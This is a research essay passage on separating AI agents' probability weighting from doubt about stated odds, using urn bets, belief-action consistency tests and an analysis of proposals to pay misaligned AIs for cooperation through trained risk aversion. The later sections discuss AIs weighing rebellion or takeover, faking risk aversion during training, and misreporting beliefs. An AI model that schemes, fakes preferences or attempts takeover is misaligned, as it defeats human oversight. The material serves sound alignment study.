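| Stated 0% and stated 100% | 0 and 100 | 10 and 90 | 0 and 80 | 0 and 80 | 10 and 90 |
| Mirror, closed boxes | 95 | 86 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
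| Mirror, boxes the agent can open | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 86 |
| 50% bet, fixed colour, then free choice | 45, then 45 | 50, then 50 | 40, then 40 | 40, then 50 | 50, then 50 |
| Event and complement, summed matching probabilities | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Mixed ticket the only best choice at some q | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but sometimes chosen |
| Indices a and b, three events | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |
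| Reported chance that the 95% bet wins | 95% | 86% | Between 76% and 96% | 76% | About 95% |
| 95% bet after ten wins in ten draws | 85 | 95 | Rises | 95 | 86 |

Four of these conditions are enough to separate the five agents. The verified draw raises the price given by agents with doubt, ambiguity aversion or suspicion, but not by agents with weighting or noise. The mirror with boxes the agent can open then distinguishes noise from weighting. Complementary bets distinguish doubt from the other two, and the free choice of colour separates ambiguity aversion from suspicion. The remaining conditions are useful because real agents may combine these tendencies and any one condition can fail.

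### The joint model

An agent may weight probabilities and also doubt some sources. If s is the source of the odds, its certainty equivalent CE for a chance p of winning x satisfies

u(CE) = w(c_s·p + (1 − c_s)·r)·u(x), with u(0) = 0.

The agent has the same functions u and w for every source, but the credibility c_s depends on the source. For the verified draw, c_s is 1 and the formula reduces to u(CE) = w(p)·u(x), so those prices measure only the agent's risk attitude.

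The agent names a price for a bet when an informant states the odds. Its belief about that bet is the verified probability at which it names the same price. Because the prize is the same in both cases, u and w cancel and need no formula. These beliefs, plotted against the stated odds, should form a straight line with slope c_s and intercept (1 − c_s)·r. Five probabilities between 0 and 1 give five points for two unknowns, c_s and r, so the data can contradict the model.

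The next table continues the five-point example, with prices for stated chances of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The third agent has a Prelec exponent of 0.8, gives the informant a credibility of 0.9, and puts r at 0.5.

| Agent | Informant's odds | Verified draw |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt only, c = 0.8 | 14, 30, 50, 70, 86 | 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 |
| Weighting only, exponent 0.62 | 14, 29, 45, 63, 85 | 14, 29, 45, 63, 85 |
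| Some of each | 14, 29, 47, 67, 85 | 9, 27, 47, 69, 91 |

The three agents' prices are similar when the informant states the odds. With a verified draw, the doubting agent's prices return to the average payoffs, the weighting agent's don't change, and the third agent's move about halfway to the average payoffs. Before rounding, the third agent pays 13.8 for the informant's 5% and 85.4 for the informant's 95%. It pays the same prices for verified chances of 9.5% and 90.5%. The line relating verified chances to the informant's has a slope of (90.5 − 9.5)/(95 − 5) = 0.9, which is the informant's credibility. Its intercept is 5%, so r is 0.05/0.1, or one half.

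### Why one source must be fully credible

Without a source fixed at c = 1, the same prices fit many combinations of weighting and doubt. Let k be any number between the highest credibility and 1. Replace the weighting function by w\*(q) = w(k·q + (1 − k)·r) and each credibility by c_s/k. Then

w\*((c_s/k)·p + (1 − c_s/k)·r) = w(c_s·p + (1 − c_s)·r),

so every price stays the same. The agent's choices reveal only the ratios between credibilities, and a flatter weighting curve can always take the place of doubt that applies to all the sources. Fixing one source at 1 settles k.

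If the agent also doubts the verified draw, the evaluation still gives the correct ratios between credibilities but not their absolute levels. Suppose the agent gives the verified draw a credibility of 0.9 and an informant 0.72. The evaluation then estimates the informant's credibility as 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. If the agent has no weighting function and r is one half, it pays 9.5 for a verified 5% chance and 90.5 for a verified 95% chance. A researcher who assumes that the agent accepts the verified odds mistakes this doubt for a mild inverse-S weighting function. The evaluation still ranks the sources correctly, and a finding that the agent trusts ordinary prompts less than the verified draw is still right.

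Stated certainties can be used to check this assumption. The agent in the example would pay only 95 for a verified chance stated as 100%, which is inconsistent with any proper weighting function. However, an agent that takes all certainties at face value would pass the check even if the assumption were false.

The model also assumes that w does not depend on the source. If every source had its own weighting function, any difference in price could come from weighting, and c_s would have no separate effect on choices. Baars and Goedde-Menke's results cast some doubt on this assumption, since people's curves differed between games with the same stated odds. *Pure Risk* (2026) models an agent that groups prizes into domains even though all the probabilities are known, which is a reason to keep the prize constant across sources. The experimenter can test the assumption by changing what the urn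 holds when the informant is wrong, or by adding confirming draws. Neither change should affect an agent that already accepts the stated odds, whatever its weighting function.

The model can include ambiguity aversion and suspicion by allowing a different r for each side of the bet. If the two values add up to 1, the agent shows ordinary doubt. A lower sum means the agent uses a pessimistic chance for whichever side it takes. The free choice of colour helps to show why it is pessimistic.

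Separating u from w takes additional gambles. With a utility of x^σ and the two-parameter Prelec curve, the price as a share of the prize is exp(−(β/σ)·(−ln p)^α). Gambles that pay a single prize or nothing therefore identify α and the ratio β/σ, but not β or σ separately. Verified gambles with two positive payoffs can separate them in principle, but simulated choices in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) suggest that this may be difficult in practice. The estimates of beliefs and utilities traded off against each other, and including choices with known odds narrowed the uncertainty about utility by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same. An evaluation that only measures credibility can avoid this problem by using the same prize throughout.

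A flexible model may fit well whether or not it is true. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) measure a model's flexibility by testing how closely it can fit artificial data that obey only basic economic restrictions. In their lottery data, a two-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory predicted certainty equivalents almost as well as the full version while ruling out considerably more possible data. Researchers should test the joint model in the same way, using random price schedules restricted only to rise with the stated probability. They can also fit each informant's line to the prices at three of the probabilities and check how well it predicts the prices at the other two.

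### Beliefs reported in a separate context

The experimenter can also ask the agent for the probability that the bet will win. This question should come in a fresh context, because whichever answer the agent gives first, the probability or the choice, may influence the other. Bini and colleagues asked for a choice, a confidence level and an explanation in a single reply, so the three are hard to treat as independent evidence.

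The question should be about the bet rather than the agent's own behaviour. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's statements about how likely it was to choose a product implied a markedly different demand curve from its actual choices. Statements about events seem more reliable. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, a single reported probability had more than 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

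A further question can leave out the informant's figure. The agent's answer then shows what it would assume without that figure, which gives an estimate of r. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses a similar separation to protect agents from bad advice. Its method extracts the advised action, estimates the value of following it and obtains a baseline action, each in a separate context, then combines the results with a Bayesian formula.

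### The conditional-independence test

A reported belief is useful here only if it contains what the agent acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a way to test this without knowing the agent's utility. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease in one context and for a diagnosis in another. If the reported probability captures everything the model knows about the disease, then among patients with the same reported probability, the diagnosis should not help to predict who is ill. In symbols,

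a ⊥ θ | P,

which means that the action a and the true state θ are independent once we know the reported probability P.

Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 60 of them, and 48 of those 60 (80%) are ill. Of the other 40, 22 (55%) are ill. The model's diagnoses therefore reflect information that its reported 70% does not.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but to different degrees. Adding the action to a statistical model that predicted the disease from the reported probability reduced its squared error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second test requires choices to move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.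 Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, and one clearly violated it.

In the urn evaluation, the true state is whether the bet wins. The experimenter checks whether the bets the agent accepted won more often than those it refused, among bets with the same sure alternative and the same reported chance of winning. Suppose the agent reports an 80% chance for bets from both a good and a poor informant, but mostly accepts those from the good one. The accepted bets will win more often, which shows that the agent's choices reflect doubts missing from its reports.

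Probability weighting cannot explain such a failure of independence. Yamin and colleagues prove that independence also holds under prospect theory, as long as the details of the case affect choices only through belief. Ambiguity aversion can explain the failure, because an agent may honestly report the same chance for two bets and still avoid the one with the less well-documented informant.

Passing the test does not show whether an agent is weighting probabilities or doubting them. Suppose an agent acts on a belief of 86% whenever it reports 95%, and its other reports are distorted just as consistently. Each report then corresponds to exactly one belief, so it contains all the information the agent uses, and the agent passes. A researcher who took the 95% literally would conclude that the agent weights probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also note that their tests cannot rule out deliberate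 misreporting. The verified draw is still needed to connect reports and choices to a known probability.

Reports and choices may also disagree because the agent reasoned differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and state probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the written reasoning. A probability reported after one piece of reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the belief behind a choice made after another. Averaging over many contexts helps. The experimenter can also continue the same written reasoning twice, once with the question and once with the choice.

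### Pitfalls

The prompts may create the doubt they are supposed to measure. An agent given a record of past mistakes can infer that someone considers reliability important, and Arnold and colleagues' results show that even irrelevant details about a reporter can matter. All informants should therefore come with records of the same length and form. Describing a safeguard against cheating can also suggest that cheating is likely. To test for this, a control prompt can describe the verification procedure for a different gamble and leave the current one unverified. If the price drops, the description itself has caused some of the doubt.

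Some agents will calculate 0.95 × 100 and pay 95 no matter who states the odds. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, report that models often treat small lotteries as maths problems and maximise the average payoff. They found that stakes of at least 1,000 were needed to reveal differences between models. An agent that pays 95 even when the informant has been wrong about eight of the last 20 urns has probably ignored the record, so its choices are poor evidence that it trusts the odds in ordinary prompts. Larger prizes may stop agents from defaulting to this calculation, but they also make the offer less believable, so they should appear with the verified draw as well as with the informants.

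In Fish and colleagues' lottery prompt, a user asks for advice about their own choice. This may keep the agent from replying that AI systems have no use for money, but it measures what the agent recommends to a person, which may be more cautious than what it would choose for itself. In the survey questions, they instead ask models to imagine themselves in the situation and answer according to their personal preferences. This makes the premise easier to accept, but the agent may then be playing a role when it answers.

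An evaluation should count refusals separately in every condition. Suppose an agent fully trusts the stated odds in seven runs out of ten, and in the other three ignores them and refuses to choose. The credibility it gives the odds averages 0.7, but an estimate based only on its recorded choices would be 1. Exclusion rules can introduce the same bias. Fish and colleagues kept 29 of their 54 models after testing for competence and consistency, which is sensible because an incoherent agent has no stable attitude to measure. However, a comprehension check that asks for the chance of winning and accepts only "95%" would exclude agents that doubt the odds, so the check should ask what the informant said instead.

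Thousands of runs of one model are repeated measurements of a single agent. They show how precisely the experimenter has measured that agent under those prompts, but not how agents in general behave. They may also contain less information than their number suggests. For example, an experimenter might draw five answers from each of five pieces of reasoning. If half of the variation comes from the shared reasoning, those 25 answers are worth about eight independent ones. The experimenter also needs the full distribution of answers, because an average hides any switching between complete trust in the stated probabilities and none. For claims about AI agents in general, the sample is the set of models tested, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

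The choice of probabilities affects which explanation appears to fit. *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that the flexibility of a weighting formula depends on the gambles in the experiment, and that an unbalanced set can make one model easier to recover than another. At 25%, 50% and 75%, the doubting agent's prices differ from those of the earlier Prelec curve with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 by about 2 or less, too little for any realistic experiment to detect. At 99% the doubting agent's price is 89 and the Prelec curve's is 96, and at 100% they are 90 and 100. Wang and colleagues' lotteries contain no probability below 10% or above 90%, so they leave out the range where these explanations differ most. Measuring prices near 0% and 100% requires small steps between the sure amounts and more repetitions. Fish and colleagues used 30 repetitions for their 1% gambles and ten for the others.

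Even a careful measurement with urns may not predict what an agent does elsewhere. In Fish and colleagues' study, models' lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was when people described real dilemmas, although their answers to a survey about risk did. Similarly, an agent that accepts an informant's count of balls may still doubt a seller's estimate of the chance that an investment will pay off. The evaluation should therefore include some sources and gambles like those the agent will meet in use.

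## What a misread curve changes in offers made to AI agents

Mistaking doubt for risk attitude could cause serious problems if developers ever bargain with an AI system. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose such bargains in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. They worry about misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Developers would modify such an AI or shut it down if it pursued its goals openly, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill would give it something to lose by having developers pay it as long as it cooperated and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it liked.

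How much an AI must be offered to cooperate depends on its attitude to risk. An AI that values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of the universe's resources. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want companies to train AIs to be risk averse about resources.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

They recommend the utility function

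u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets its risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. An agent with this function also makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor, which explains the name "constant absolute risk aversion", or CARA. With α = 0.01, the agent values an even chance of $100 at about $38.

Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability s, and that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars with probability q. A successful rebellion has a utility of almost 1, and failure or a broken promise leaves the agent with nothing. It cooperates if q·(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than s, so the payment must exceed

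x = −(1/α)·ln(1 − s/q).

With s at 50% and q at 51%, Thornley and MacAskill put the necessary payment at about $394. If the agent discounts future money at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. By the same formula, the payment falls to $179 if q is 60% and to $81 if q is 90%. If q is 50% or less, no payment is enough.

An agent with α = 0.000001 would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which they think could still be worth paying for very capable AI labour. That agent is almost neutral when prizes are around $1,000, so an evaluation with small prizes would have trouble distinguishing it from an agent that no affordable payment could satisfy.

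The probability weighting curve usually found in people would not help secure an AI agent's cooperation, even if it reflected a real risk attitude. With linear utility and a Prelec exponent of 0.62, an agent gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.451 and a 51% chance a weight of 0.457. If rebellion had a 50% chance of success and the promised payment a 51% chance of arriving, the agent would want nearly 99% of the universe's resources to cooperate. The curve also overweights small probabilities, which makes unlikely rebellions more attractive. If rebellion had a 1% chance of success, this agent would want 7.6% of the universe's resources to cooperate, even if it were certain of payment.

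Doubt can also look like the risk aversion the proposal needs. Suppose an agent values an even chance of $100 at $38. If it has the CARA function and trusts the developers completely, it will prefer any payment above $69 for cooperating to a 50% chance of a successful rebellion. The agent may instead have linear utility and expect the experimenter to pay out only 76% of the time. If it trusts the developers no more than the experimenter, they would have to promise it 66% of the universe's resources to secure its cooperation. A developer who attributed the $38 to risk aversion would badly underestimate the danger from this agent.

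### Why a small promise may be easier to believe

Thornley and MacAskill expect capable AIs to realise that such small sums cost developers little. Small payments also let developers build a long record of paying. Thornley and MacAskill suggest public commitments, honesty policies, teams responsible for paying AIs, and channels in which developers never make false offers. A charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs could give further assurance.

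They acknowledge that trust will still be hard to establish. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, including any evidence that they keep their promises. Developers and users will probably also make false offers, which would give AIs reason to doubt the real ones. If payment comes years later, society may have changed so much that nobody honours the promise.

### Two reasons to refuse the same offer

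Suppose someone offers an agent a sure 10 if it gives up a 50% chance of 18. The agent can take the gamble without relying on that person, so doubt about payment affects only the 10. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to receiving the 10. With linear utility, it accepts if 10q > 9, so q must be above 0.90. With square-root utility, it accepts if q·√10 > 0.5·√18, so q must be above about 0.67.

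A refusal could come from a risk-neutral agent with q at 0.8 or a risk-averse agent with q at 0.6. Training the risk-neutral agent to have square-root utility would make it accept without any increase in trust. The risk-averse agent already has square-root utility and needs more trust, which a record of kept promises could supply. If an agent starts with no opinion of the person and updates by Laplace's rule, two kept promises and none broken raise q to 0.75, which is enough for an agent with square-root utility to accept. An agent with linear utility would need nine kept promises and none broken. If q is below 0.5, no amount of risk aversion will make the agent accept, because the gamble is more likely to pay than the promise.

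Developers can find out which problem they have by asking the agent for the smallest sure amount it would accept, first as a promise and then as money it can verify it has received. A neutral agent with q at 0.8 and a square-root agent with q at 0.63 both have a minimum of about 11.25 when the money is only promised. When they can verify the money, the minimum falls to 9 for the neutral agent and 4.5 for the square-root agent.

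If the amounts are in dollars, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 needs q above 0.87, because it is nearly risk-neutral over such small sums. When the choice is between $1,000 and an even chance of $1,800, its threshold falls to just above 0.50, while the other two agents' thresholds stay the same. A refusal at low stakes therefore doesn't show that the training has failed.

### Training agents to be risk averse

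Developers can afford to train agents only on small gambles, but the proposal works only if the resulting caution carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles, then tested it on choices between a safer "cooperate" option and a riskier one with an astronomical prize. Before this training, the model chose the safer option 2% of the time.

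Training on worked examples of CARA choices raised that rate to about 70%, whether or not any examples contained exact ties. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 52%, and adding a direction to the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

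*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the desired character to the model in words instead of showing it example gambles. The description, called a "constitution", contains statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the CARA formula. One copy of the model acts as teacher with this text in its prompt. A second copy, without the text, answers open-ended questions about uncertain decisions and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would give to each word. The training questions never use the benchmark's format of listed options with numerical odds.

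The table shows how often each model made the choice a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would make, before and after training with its best constitution.

| Model | Average of three stakes levels | Astronomical stakes | Test for excessive caution | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 41% → 44% | 60% → 55% | 45% → 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 4% → 87% | 79% → 76% | 23% → 57% |
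| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 6% → 31% | 68% → 63% | 32% → 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 3% → 97% | 82% → 62% | 21% → 26% |

The method worked well on the Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models, although all four followed the constitution when it was in their prompt. The scores in the table are also inflated, because Dhoot and colleagues chose each model's best constitution out of twelve by its score on the three stakes levels. With the other eleven, Gemma-4-31B scored between 38% and 91% at astronomical stakes. Training on worked examples with ties did nearly as well on that model, averaging 89% over the three levels.

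When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by replacing the numbers with words or having the model act through a software tool, the character-trained Qwen models did much better than those trained on example choices, but this was not true of the Gemma models. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more.

Gemma-4-31B's worse score on the test for excessive caution is a warning sign, since an agent that is too risk averse can also misbehave. An agent with α at 0.1 would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. But the test is imperfect, because in the example that Dhoot and colleagues print, a risk-neutral agent makes the same wrong choice as an overcautious one.

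Neither study tests whether a model would trust a real promise. The benchmark asks the model to imagine that it has a bank account and its creators are offering it a prize. In the main tests, Dhoot and colleagues instructed models to prefer the simplest reading and not to discuss alternative interpretations, which discourages doubt about the odds. A trained model might avoid astronomical gambles because it has learned to disbelieve very large prizes. Such a model could still choose to rebel if it thought the opportunity was real. All four untrained models chose the risky option most often when the prizes were largest, so they show little sign of such disbelief. Asking the trained models how likely they thought each prize was would test for it directly.

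### Objections and replies

A sufficiently powerful AI may be more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would then fail. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment and help to align later systems. Larger payments also leave more room for error. An agent certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it rebels only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99.97%.

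Another worry is that a misaligned AI could pretend to be risk averse during training. One reply is that risk aversion is a fairly simple trait, so training may instil it before the AI can deceive its developers. The evidence offered for quick learning is an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. This shows that a model can learn the behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show that a scheming model would adopt the preference.

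Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's cooperation. A CARA agent would choose $394 from developers it thinks are 51% likely to keep their promise over the whole universe from an outsider it thinks is 50% likely to do so. This preference protects the developers only while the AI finds them more credible, and would favour a rival that built a better record.

CARA agents also give large losses far more weight than large gains, so they might take over to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill answer that such an agent cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and can use its pay to soften the catastrophe. They concede that the agent might still refuse an instruction that made a very unlikely catastrophe 1,000 times more likely, unless it was more than 99.9% sure that it could receive and spend its pay if the catastrophe happened. They therefore advise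 against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

Risk aversion may also have a drawback. One critic argues that a risk-neutral AI is more likely to attempt a takeover and fail, and that a failed attempt would be more convincing evidence of misalignment than a deal. Thornley replies that such an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, and that deals can also produce useful safety research. The critic would still choose risk-averse AIs on balance, but worries that a very cautious AI might avoid deals as well as rebellion, perhaps because it suspects a trap, and further training in risk aversion would not remove that suspicion.

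Developers may also be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for it later, when developers can judge it. With a five-year delay, discounting alone raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633. The delay also gives the agent more reason to doubt that it will receive the money, and a larger sum cannot make up for that doubt if q falls below s.

### Choosing on a user's behalf

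An agent that handles someone else's money should usually follow that person's attitude to risk, but it need not accept the odds a seller states. Suppose an investment costs 55 and the seller claims a 70% chance that it will pay 100. A risk-neutral agent that gives the claim a credibility of 0.7, and expects nothing if it is false, puts the chance of payment at 49%. It therefore values the investment at 49 and declines. If its doubts are justified, it spares a risk-neutral user a bad purchase. An agent that believed the 70% but applied square-root utility would also value the investment at 49 and decline. If the seller's claim is true, that agent's refusal loses the same user an average gain of 15.

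Under the constitution that Dhoot and colleagues used, the agent should apply its own risk aversion only to its own resources and follow the user's preferences when handling the user's resources. But in their test with a user's money, they count the CARA choice as correct. Gemma-4-31B's score on that test rose by only 5 points after character training, while training on examples with ties raised it to 81%. If the user is risk neutral, the lower score may be better.

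Caution can also come from ordinary safety training. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk averse and also affected their economic forecasts. A forecast expresses a belief, so the training may have changed what the models expect as well as how they value risk.

A developer could match an agent to a particular user by fitting a curve to that person's past choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares ways of adjusting a model's risk preferences and finds that further training is more reliable than prompting. But the user's curve can reflect doubt about stated odds as well as their attitude to risk. If a user treated a stated 95% as 86% because they distrusted earlier sellers, an agent that copied their curve would undervalue a 95% chance it had verified.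 If the agent had already lowered the 95% to 86% because it distrusted the current seller, applying the user's curve would lower it again, to 79%. The agent can avoid both errors by telling the user its own estimate of the chance and asking separately how much risk they want to take.

Developers who want to correct an agent's caution face the same ambiguity. Suppose an agent will pay only 86 from a user's funds for a stated 95% chance of winning 100, and its developers train it to pay 95. It may learn to stop weighting probabilities or to believe whatever odds it reads. In the second case, a seller could claim a 95% chance for a gamble that wins half the time, and the agent would pay 95 for something worth 50.
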